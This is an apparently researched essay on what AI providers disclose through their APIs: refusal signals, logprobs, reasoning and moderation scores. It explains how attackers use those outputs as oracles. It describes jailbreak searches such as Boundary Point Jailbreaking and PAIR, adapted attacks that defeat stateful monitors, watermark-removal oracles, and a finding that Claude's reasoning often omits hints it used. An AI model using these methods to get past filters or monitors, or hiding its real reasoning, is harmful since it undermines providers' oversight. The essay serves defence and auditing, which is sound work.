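A hosted model has no such test. It has to give useful answers to whatever people type, and there is no formal definition of a harmful request. A question about how a poison works could come from a nurse, a crime novelist or a poisoner. A filter will block some honest people and let some attackers through. Attackers can then compare refusals with answers, which cryptography's repairs prevent by ensuring that attackers see only one kind of reply.

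### A single refusal at a single speed

Under the single-error-message rule, a provider would give every refusal the same wording and status code, with no stated reason. This would hide which layer produced the refusal, but an attacker could still tell a refusal from an answer. This gives the attacker a decision oracle, which the UK AI Security Institute found was enough to defeat deployed filters.

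The big providers don't even go that far. Anthropic usually names the policy area behind a block, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a separate error code for suspicious cybersecurity activity. These details help honest developers decide what to do next. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, an app can retry a request refused in the cyber category on another Claude model. If the request was refused as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, Anthropic doesn't recommend another model, and the developer has to change the prompt.

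For AI models, the counterpart of constant-time code is to pad the time each reply takes. Yan and Zhang built this defense for caches, but it reduced speed considerably, and full constant time would reduce it far more. A decryption takes a fraction of a second, so making every one take as long as the slowest adds little delay. But a model takes much longer to write a 1,000-token answer than a 20-token refusal. To hide that difference completely, the provider would have to hold back every reply until the longest permitted answer could have finished.

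Some safety checks delay answers. OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer to a user it suspects while it runs more checks. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean that the user broke the rules. But the delay suggests to an attacker that something in the request looked suspicious. OpenAI could hide this by delaying every answer, but then honest users whose requests need no extra checks would have to wait too.

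### Checking the sender instead of the prompt

An input filter runs before the model, just as the tag check in encrypt-then-MAC runs before decryption, but the filter has to interpret the prompt. The tag check doesn't have to interpret the message, because it verifies only that someone with the key wrote it and that nobody changed it. That is enough for a decryption service, which trusts whoever has the key. A model's provider could check the same thing, but attackers would often pass because they are paying customers with valid accounts.

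*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no general method can certify prompts as harmless with little computation. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open. It constructs a model that opens such a puzzle and follows the harmful instructions inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzle in time, or even distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

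The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, and the researchers acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, so the theorem doesn't show that filters must fail on the models people use today. But it shows that a provider can't expect a filter to give a guarantee like an integrity tag's if the filter uses little compute and knows nothing about the model's internals. A slower filter could also open the puzzle, but it might need about as much compute as the model.

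Anthropic and OpenAI both verify senders for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals access to models that block fewer of their requests. Applicants describe their work and prove their identity. Only one of the three access levels is open to individuals, and users at that level have until December 15, 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the passwords that programs send with each request. OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, checks individuals' identity and hardware security keys.

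A verified sender can still misuse the model or lose control of an account. Anthropic therefore normally requires approved customers to let it retain their data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access. Verifying senders reduces the need to judge each prompt but doesn't eliminate it. It also doesn't help honest people whose identity or work the provider can't confirm.

### Decoy answers

For a language model, the equivalent of implicit rejection's substitute key would be an answer that looks plausible but is useless. *HoneyTrap* (2026) proposes a defence of this kind that uses several cooperating AI agents. One agent is meant to convince attackers that they are close to succeeding by giving vague but excessively detailed replies that contain nothing harmful.

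If a decoy answer works, the attacker can't tell a failure from a success and so loses the decision oracle. A substitute key is convincing because real keys also look random. But people can check a model's answer against other sources or try it out, so the decoy only works on attackers who can't do that.

Decoy answers are also much worse for honest users than substitute keys are. A substitute key makes the connection fail, so the user knows something went wrong and can try again, but a user who gets a decoy answer may believe it. For example, a pharmacist who asks about a dangerous combination of drugs could receive a false answer stated confidently.

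Decoys would probably deceive more honest people than attackers, because attacks are rare. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that wrongly blocked 0.35% of harmless requests. Suppose a service with that filter receives a million requests, including 100 attacks, and the filter catches 90 of the attacks. It would also catch about 3,500 harmless requests, so 97% of the decoys would go to honest people.

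Anthropic takes the opposite approach for some kinds of request. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes how Anthropic can switch a flagged request from one of its stronger models to a less capable one. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label naming the model that answered. An attacker learns that the filter flagged the request, but an honest user gets a real answer and can report a mistaken flag.

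### Removing the feature

Removing a feature works as well for a model as it did for TLS. If an interface returns no logprobs, nobody can use them to score inputs. The provider doesn't have to define harm or tell attackers from customers, but everyone loses the feature.

Anything the model can put into words is harder to remove, including the visible reasoning that helped attackers in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests. Anthropic gives developers a summary of Claude's reasoning, but a user could ask the model to write out the full version, so Anthropic has added a classifier that blocks such requests. Its main purpose is to stop competitors from training models on the reasoning. Removing the feature therefore depends on another filter, which will also make mistakes.

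### Watermark detectors

Digital watermarks are an intermediate case. A watermark is a faint pattern, hidden in a picture or in a text's choice of words, that a detector with a secret key can recognize. Unlike an integrity tag, it has to survive ordinary changes such as compression.

A simple detector gives each picture a score and reports a watermark if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and a marked picture scores 30. Compressing the picture might lower the score to 22, and cropping it might lower the score to 14, but the detector would still find the watermark. An integrity tag would fail verification if a single bit changed.

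This tolerance lets an attacker approach the threshold gradually. Researchers have studied watermark detectors as oracles since the 1990s. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes an oracle attack as repeatedly changing a picture, with access to a detector, until the watermark is no longer detectable. *VOW* (2026) reviews early work by Linnartz and van Dijk, who analysed what repeated yes-or-no verdicts leak, and by Kalker and colleagues, who estimated the watermark's secret pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can remove it cleanly or forge it onto other pictures.

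*Fraternal Twins* points out that removing a watermark resembles fooling a classifier, and that estimating the watermark's pattern resembles model extraction. Watermarking and machine learning research now share tools. For example, *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) includes tests in which an attacker can query the detector and uses a search method designed for classifiers.

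A watermark detector has an exact rule, like an integrity check, but must accept inexact inputs, like a model. The history of watermark detectors suggests that defining harm exactly wouldn't be enough to make a model's verdicts safe to reveal. Integrity checks have the further advantage that an attacker can't get closer to a valid tag by making small changes.

The defences that *VOW* reviews either make the detector's boundary harder to exploit or look for related queries. *VOW*'s own system can't use the second approach because it hides users' texts from the detection service to protect their privacy. Most AI providers can read their customers' prompts, so they can check many queries together for signs of an attacker's search.

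### What a flagged query costs

TLS limited searches across many queries almost by accident, because each error led to a new key and made much of what an attacker had learned useless. An AI provider can't easily do the same, because every customer faces the same filter and what an attacker learns with one account still applies when they open another.

Rate limits are weak against attackers with many accounts, and they apply equally to honest and malicious queries. Sabolić and colleagues allowed one of their attacks up to 250,000 queries per goal. Using them all would take a single account 250 days at 1,000 queries a day, but a limit that low would also restrict businesses that send thousands of harmless requests a day.

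Providers can instead limit how many flagged queries a customer can make. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should count these separately when they measure what an attack costs. Their formula is

cost = *c*₀*Q* + *c*₁*F*,

where *Q* is the total number of queries, *F* is the number that the filter flags, *c*₀ is the basic cost of any query, and *c*₁ is the extra cost of a flagged one. The basic cost is usually a small fee. The extra cost can include a suspended account and the trouble of opening a new one.

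The researchers tested two searches against a commercial detector of sexual images, one of them designed to avoid being flagged. The last column of the table assumes a platform that restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta did.

| Search | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Designed to avoid flags | 311 | 79 | 12 |

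The second search uses 38% more queries in total but about half as many accounts. Under the formula above, it costs less overall once the extra cost of a flag reaches roughly that of one ordinary query. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that on platforms like Facebook and Twitter, a flag costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

Counting only flagged queries can mislead too. Another of their searches reduced the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, but made at least 350 times as many queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that the unflagged queries can then matter more than the flagged ones. Avoiding flags also has limited benefit, since *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert defenders.

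A blocked query can cost an attacker less in fees than an answered one, because Anthropic doesn't charge for a cybersecurity request that it blocks before the model has written anything. It charges for blocks in three other categories, including biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose those three because it had measured few false alarms in them as of September 2026. All blocked requests count towards the customer's rate limit.

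Losing an account is the larger setback for an attacker. OpenAI sorts GPT-5 requests by risk. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If they continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model. Microsoft also monitors its OpenAI service for abuse patterns, and its employees can review what the system flags.

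*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that attackers may try to avoid account-based limits by switching between accounts. Apps make this harder to police because one company's account may carry requests from thousands of people. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers attach a stable identifier for each user, so that it can block one person instead of the whole company. It also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

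Mistakes can harm honest users. OpenAI says its cybersecurity checks may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work. The resulting restrictions are temporary, and users can appeal them. Under the GPT-5 rules, however, OpenAI currently can't unblock an individual identifier after blocking it.

### Recognizing a search

A provider can also look for the similar queries that a search tends to produce, even if the filter flags none of them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed this for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their system is stateful, meaning it remembers earlier queries. It compares each new image with the 50 most similar ones from the same account and raises an alarm if they are too close on average. The provider then bans the account.

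The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would raise an alarm. The best attack they found, a search adapted to avoid detection, still raised 97 alarms on average before it succeeded, so an attacker would have needed about 97 accounts. But a service that received a million ordinary pictures a day would have about 1,000 false alarms daily.

An attacker could also learn how the system judges similarity by watching when the provider bans each account, gaining about 5.6 bits per account in the best case. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying each ban until the account's query count reaches the next power of two, such as 64 or 128. If nobody can make more than about a million queries, a ban can come at only 21 points, so each ban reveals at most log₂ 21, or 4.4, bits. But an account may then last up to twice as long, so the attacker might need only half as many accounts.

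*Blacklight* removed the dependence on accounts. It compares each query with recent queries from all users and rejects any that are too similar to earlier ones, instead of banning the sender. It stopped every standard attack in its tests. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, confirmed this result but showed that the rejections were themselves an oracle, because they revealed which queries the system considered similar. Attacks that used this information succeeded almost 100% of the time against *Blacklight* and three other stateful defences.

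A provider can't solve this just by making the detector stricter. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries such systems can detect at a given rate of false alarms. Some honest users also send long runs of similar queries, such as stills from a security camera (*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, 2026).

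Language models make the problem harder, because people can phrase the same request in many ways and many honest users ask about the same things. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for cyberattacks that attackers split into harmless-looking tasks across many accounts. It groups similar conversations from all users and sends a group to a language model for review only when the evidence looks suspicious. The monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

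The researchers compared the new monitor with one that judges each conversation separately. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary one 55%. Both wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations, or about 400 out of 27,200. At ten to one, the new monitor caught more than 80% of attacks, with a somewhat higher rate of false alarms. Its advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and that share may be far larger on a real service than in either test.

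Sabolić and colleagues adapted this monitor to detect people searching for a prompt that gets past a filter. They tested it against the UK AI Security Institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking and against PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Filter that judges each request alone | Filter plus monitor | Filter plus monitor, adapted attacks |
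| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% | 97% to 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% |

The monitor stopped nearly all the standard attacks, but not the ones the researchers designed to defeat it. Some of these adapted attacks were given information about the monitor's settings. When the researchers withheld which embedding model it used, one version of Boundary Point Jailbreaking still succeeded at least 89% of the time. They tested only a system they had built from general-purpose models, so a provider's version might do better.

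The monitor also increased the share of harmless requests blocked, from 0.35% to 3.5%. A service with ten million harmless requests a day would mistakenly block 350,000 of them instead of 35,000. The researchers think better instructions for the model that reviews the groups could reduce these mistakes. But an attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose, because the monitor blocks a whole group of similar requests at once. With 250 queries, 0.1% of the traffic, the researchers increased the share of harmless requests blocked by another 5.2 percentage points.

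## What do customers lose when outputs are withheld?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on September 3, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the model doesn't support logprobs or let customers set the temperature, so developers who depended on logprobs had to do without them.

For the rest of the GPT-6 family, access to logprobs depends on reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from a request unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. So a customer who wants logprobs has to use one of the first three with reasoning off, and even then OpenAI only implies that the request will work.

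The restriction is older than GPT-6. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported losing logprobs after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. The developer had used them to judge answers drawn from retrieved documents. Another user replied that no OpenAI reasoning model had returned logprobs since o1-preview in 2024.

Some later models returned logprobs with reasoning off, but not reliably. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got logprobs for up to five candidates per token from GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token, but requesting two or more candidates caused a server error. GPT-5.4 later began returning logprobs for 20 candidates, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

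OpenAI's 2024 limits on logit bias followed a security report, but the company gives no reason for this restriction in its changelog or guide. Logprobs are less useful for a reasoning model because the answer follows from reasoning the model has already done. If that reasoning concluded "this is a billing question", the word "billing" in the answer will have a probability near 100%, however doubtful the reasoning was.

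Anthropic sold Claude for years without offering logprobs. Google Cloud's reference for Gemini describes fields for them. Hosts of open-weight models, such as Fireworks and Together AI, have offered them as an option. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can compute logprobs for every token.

Speech recognition customers may be the next to lose logprobs. Microsoft says logprobs can show how confident OpenAI's GPT-4o transcription models are in a transcript, and it lists only those models as supporting them. OpenAI will shut those models down on February 26, 2027.

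### What developers did with logprobs

In its 2023 guide to logprobs, now archived, OpenAI suggested several uses besides sorting headlines, including autocomplete. The sample code treated a suggestion as confident if its probability was above 95% and doubtful if it was below 60%. After "My least favorite TV", for example, the model assigned "show" a probability of only 56%.

Another was ranking several drafts of the same text. A sentence's total probability is a poor guide because it shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 90%, a sentence of ten tokens has a probability of 35% and one of 20 tokens has 12%. The average logprob per token is −0.105 in both cases, so developers compare averages instead. They also use a related measure called perplexity. For a text of *m* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, it is

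perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₘ) / *m*).

If every token has a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Comparing perplexities can show which of two prompts leads the model to assign lower probabilities to the tokens in its answers.

The guide also includes a test in which a model checked whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer a question. The model gave its answers a probability of almost 100% for two easy questions. It also gave a probability of 99.59% to its answer that the article fully covered which concepts Lovelace developed with Charles Babbage, although the article covered that only in part. So a developer can't read a logprob as the chance that an answer is right without first testing how well the two match.

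### What a firm loses with labels alone

Suppose a firm uses a model to sort 10,000 support tickets a month. An employee can check a ticket for $1, and a wrongly sorted ticket costs the firm $10. From past tickets with known answers, the firm has worked out how often the model is wrong at each level of confidence:

| Model's confidence | Tickets | Wrong labels | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
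| Above 99% | 7,000 | 70 | 1% |
| 90% to 99% | 1,800 | 90 | 5% |
| 70% to 90% | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Below 70% | 400 | 180 | 45% |

A check is worth paying for if the chance of a mistake times its cost is more than the cost of the check. With an error rate *e*, that means

*e* × $10 > $1, or *e* > 10%.

The firm should therefore check the last two groups, which have 12% of the tickets and 68% of the mistakes.

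Without logprobs, the firm knows only that about 5% of the 10,000 labels are wrong. Checking a random ticket costs a dollar and saves 50 cents on average, so the firm is better off checking none.

| What the firm checks | Cost of checking | Mistakes left | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0 | 500 | $5,000 |
| 1,200 tickets at random | $1,200 | 440 | $5,600 |
| The 1,200 least certain tickets | $1,200 | 160 | $2,800 |

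In this example, losing logprobs costs the firm $2,200 a month, even though the model is just as accurate. A real firm would probably lose less, because it could learn which categories the model tends to confuse and check those.

Whichever score the firm uses, it also needs tickets with known answers to choose a threshold. Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, notes that a company may already have them, for instance in a record of which team resolved each ticket. But someone has to check that the record is correct and covers the same question the company is asking the model.

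Thresholds matter because a score can separate good outputs from bad ones very well and still be far off as a probability. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, give the example of a model that scores every failure 0.40 and everything else 0.10. With a threshold of 0.30 it makes no mistakes, but with the usual default of 0.50 it misses every failure. A customer who sees only the labels at the default threshold would conclude that the model was useless and would have no way to change the threshold.

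### Asking ten times, or just asking

The most obvious substitute for a logprob is to send the same request several times and count how often the answers agree. This can suit reasoning models better, because the model reasons from scratch each time and any uncertainty appears as different answers.

The price depends on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If a ticket takes 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, including the reasoning, sorting all 10,000 costs $40, and doing it ten times costs $400. The firm above can afford the extra $360, but a company that sorts millions of messages with no staff to check them might not bother. Ten answers may take too long for a voice assistant, although it could request them all at once.

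Ten answers also give a coarser score. If the model would choose a label 95% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten answers will differ. If it would choose the label 80% of the time, there is still an 11% chance that all ten will be the same.

Suppose the average confidence in the four groups of tickets is 99.5%, 95%, 80% and 55%, and repeated answers vary accordingly. If the firm checks every ticket on which at least two of the ten answers differ from the model's preferred label, it will check about 1,050 tickets and correct about 280 mistakes. Including the extra queries, its total cost is about $3,600. Repeated sampling recovers roughly two thirds of the savings from logprobs.

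Customers can instead ask the model how confident it is, which adds only a few tokens to the answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. The models' stated confidence was typically closer to their real accuracy than probabilities estimated by repeated sampling, and the average gap was often half as large.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) reported less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* Models tended to overstate their confidence. The paper also measured how often a method assigns higher confidence to a random correct answer than to a random wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. In one comparison, a method that used only the model's text scored 0.522, and one that used internal information such as token probabilities scored 0.605. The internal information helped, but neither method distinguished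 correct answers from wrong ones well.

Both results can be right because they measure different things. A model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its confidence as 80% is perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but that score doesn't help the firm choose which tickets to send to a person. For that choice, ranking correct answers above wrong ones matters more than calibration, and the firm can correct for poor calibration by moving the threshold. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison on a current one.

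Logprobs also have calibration problems. On a multiple-choice test, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.007 to 0.074 after the training that turned the model into an assistant, according to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023).

### Scores that providers have added

While OpenAI was removing logprobs from its strongest models, it was also adding new scores through the Decisions API, which it released in beta on October 6, 2026, and made generally available on October 22. The developer supplies text, images or structured data and can ask up to 400 questions per request. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a news report based on OpenAI's announcement, the developer can ask how likely a statement about the input is to be true, have the service pick from a fixed list of options, or have it grade the input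 on a scale the developer defines.

Willison (2026), in *Release*, asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals. The reply gave a probability of 0.0.

The service costs 10 cents per million input tokens, and output is free. Asking one question about each of the firm's 10,000 tickets, at 500 tokens each, would cost about 50 cents. Box, which stores and manages business documents, told OpenAI that it uses the service to route documents and sends lower-confidence cases to reviewers. In Box's test of only 30 documents, routing was about five times faster than through OpenAI's ordinary interface and just as accurate.

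A company called TypeSafe sold a similar model, Jev, before OpenAI did, and Google announced its own version on November 11. *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) describes the decisions from Google's version as "calibrated" and says it can evaluate 1,000 questions in one pass.

Husain and Saha compared six decision models, including Jev and OpenAI's, on 100 logs from an AI agent that leases apartments. People had already labelled each log, and the models had to spot the ones with an error, such as a failed booking. OpenAI's scores separated good logs from bad ones best. Husain and Saha wanted a model to catch at least 80% of the errors, and at least 80% of its alarms to be real. OpenAI's model, Perplexity's and the larger of Liquid's two could do both with a suitable threshold. This is a small test of one task, but it suggests that a developer who used logprobs only to sort things into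 categories now has a good replacement.

The replacement doesn't cover the other uses. OpenAI's decisions come from GPT-6 Luna, the company's cheapest GPT-6 model, and are answers to the developer's question about an input. A developer can't use them to find the probability GPT-6 Astra assigned to a sentence it wrote, or to calculate perplexity.

On June 4, OpenAI also began offering moderation scores in the same reply as a model's answer. The reply includes one set of results for the customer's input and another for the model's output. Each set has the same flags and category scores as OpenAI's separate moderation service, and shows whether a score applies to text, images or both. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

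Developers have to interpret these scores with care. A refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful thing it is refusing to help with, and OpenAI advises against using the scores to block content automatically. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so a threshold that works today may need adjusting. If an app streams its answers, the scores arrive only once the answer is complete, when the user may have already read most of it.

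### Paying for reasoning you can't read

OpenAI has withheld its models' full reasoning since it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* says the company weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which meant leaving its content unrestricted, and it didn't want to show users the unfiltered text. ChatGPT users got a summary instead.

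Anthropic was more open at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, showed its reasoning in full, though Anthropic warned that attackers might use it to find better ways around the model's safeguards. Kaneko and Baldwin's tests, in which visible reasoning greatly sped up attacks, support this concern. When Anthropic released Claude 4 that May, it began using a smaller model to summarize long reasoning. It said that only about 5% of cases needed this, and that customers who wanted the full text could contact its sales team. Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries at around the same time.

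The other stated concern is copying, which is the main reason Anthropic now blocks requests for Claude's full reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed that small open models became much better at mathematics after training on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1. A competitor could train its own models the same way on any reasoning it can read.

For developers, full reasoning was mainly a debugging tool. For example, a shop's AI agent might refund an order 38 days after the sale, although the policy allows 30. The full reasoning might show that the agent counted business days, which the shop could fix by specifying calendar days in the policy. A summary might show only that the agent checked the refund policy and found the order eligible. The developer would then have to guess the cause, change something and run the agent again. Developers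 complained of this after Google's change, according to a June 2025 VentureBeat report whose headline described them as "debugging blind".

Customers also pay for reasoning they can't see. OpenAI and Anthropic bill for all of it, even if the customer gets only a summary. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, 3,000 tokens of reasoning cost 3 cents and a 200-token answer costs 0.2 cents. The customer can see how many tokens the reasoning took but can't check whether those tokens were useful.

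OpenAI's GPT-6 guide suggests a partial substitute for the full reasoning. If a file of instructions makes GPT-6 Astra stop work or ask for permission, the developer can have the model name the file and quote the passage responsible. The developer can then check that the passage exists, but not that it was the cause. Full reasoning doesn't settle that question either. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer a question, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

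## What do researchers and auditors lose, and can they get access another way?

In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. They affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). Customers had no easy way to notice. A provider can change a model, its hidden instructions or the software that runs it without changing the name it sells the model under.

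Logprobs let outsiders detect such changes for the same reason that they help attackers: they can move when the text doesn't.

### Watching for silent changes

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a very cheap test on this. They send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logprobs that come with it. Identical queries don't always return identical logprobs, because the server processes each one alongside other people's requests and may use different processors. The researchers therefore take several readings at two different times, average the logprobs for each token, and calculate

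*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ|) / *k*,

where *a* and *b* are a token's earlier and later averages and *k* is the number of tokens. Suppose an update shifts the three-word model from the beginning like this:

| Next token | Earlier average | Later average | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mat | −0.41 | −0.45 | 0.04 |
| sofa | −1.41 | −1.35 | 0.06 |
| roof | −2.41 | −2.30 | 0.11 |

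Here *S* is 0.07. To check whether noise could explain this, the researchers pool all the readings, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate *S*. If only 1% of the random splits give a value of 0.07 or more, the model has probably changed. The probability of "mat" has fallen only from 66.5% to 64%, which would be hard to notice in the text.

The researchers tried the test on five open models, making 58 altered versions of each by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding noise to them. They compared it with two methods that use only text. Each score in the table is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5.

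| Method | Score | Cost of hourly readings for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer texts | 0.670 | $146 |

The logprob test could detect one step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute, was harder for every method to detect because it changes the weights much less. The largest model in the experiment had only 8 billion parameters, so the exact sensitivity may differ for commercial models.

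Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Without confirmation, outsiders can't tell whether a provider retrained a model, compressed it, or just installed new software.

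The method works only on endpoints that return logprobs, which were 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter. Nobody can run it on GPT-6 Astra. Smaller restrictions matter less. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter. At the prices in the table, that would raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70.

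### Checking from the text alone

The newer paper by Chauvin and colleagues gets close to the same accuracy without logprobs. It uses prompts on which two tokens tie for first place. If one token's logit then rises by *d* above the other's, the model chooses it with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*/*T*)),

where *T* is the temperature. For *d* = 0.01, that is 50.2% at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.01 and almost 100% at 0.001. At very low temperatures, a tiny change in the model therefore turns a mixture of two answers into a single answer, which anyone can see in the text.

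On a larger set of altered models, this test scored 0.90 at about $2.20 a year, while the next best text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They also monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms that one of these changes occurred when the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

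The 131 endpoints didn't include the most expensive models, because the researchers left out anything that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. The test also needs a low temperature, which customers can't set on GPT-6 Astra. It failed on two Amazon endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first token the model produced. Providers restrict temperature and hide reasoning for other reasons, but both restrictions also hinder the best substitute for logprobs.

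A customer may also want to know whether a provider is running the model it advertises. A smaller model costs less to run, and so does a quantized one, whose weights the provider has rounded to save memory. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from a provider with answers from the genuine model, counting how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the average matches within each set of answers and *B* is the average match between the sets, the distance is

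*D* = *W*₁ + *W*₂ − 2*B*.

If answers match at 12% of positions within each set but 9% between the two sets, *D* is 0.12 + 0.12 − (2 × 0.09) = 0.06. *D* should be close to zero for two samples from the same model.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected quantized or watermarked models 77% of the time. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per check. Some of the flagged versions differed more from Meta's original than an entirely different model would. A badly configured server can also change the answers, so a flag doesn't prove dishonesty.

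Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, were less optimistic about tests that rely on text. The classifiers they trained to tell quantized models from the originals did no better than guessing. Benchmarks barely helped either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantized version scored 77.8%. When they applied the test from Gao and colleagues to smaller models, it caught quantization less than 20% of the time. With larger models, a provider could avoid detection by using the quantized version for only one answer in five.

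Logprobs gave Cai and colleagues a stronger signal, but the method compares them with logprobs from a genuine copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Logprobs also vary slightly with the software and processor. Monitoring one endpoint over time doesn't require a copy, but it can't show that the provider was running the right model at the start.

A provider could also recognize an audit and answer only those queries with the genuine model. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can prove which model is running. The hardware reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%, but it works only if the provider agrees to install it.

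The latest text-only test is aimed at resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) had found that one unofficial reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o mini" gave measurably different answers from OpenAI's. In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues published *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, which relies on models' habits when they choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Suppose the genuine model picks 7 in 60% of its replies and a cheaper one picks it in 20%. If a reseller's replies contain 7 half the time, the reseller may be using the cheaper model for

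(60 − 50) / (60 − 20) = 25%

of requests. The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. With 250 requests, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents, they detected most complete substitutions, though they tested the estimates for partial substitution only in simulations. The method needs a trusted source of the genuine model, so it can check a reseller against OpenAI but can't check OpenAI itself. Changed settings, such as a different system message, sometimes looked like a substitution too. All the swaps were between two of the 16 models, which leaves open how well the test would catch a quantized copy of the right one.

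### Who refused?

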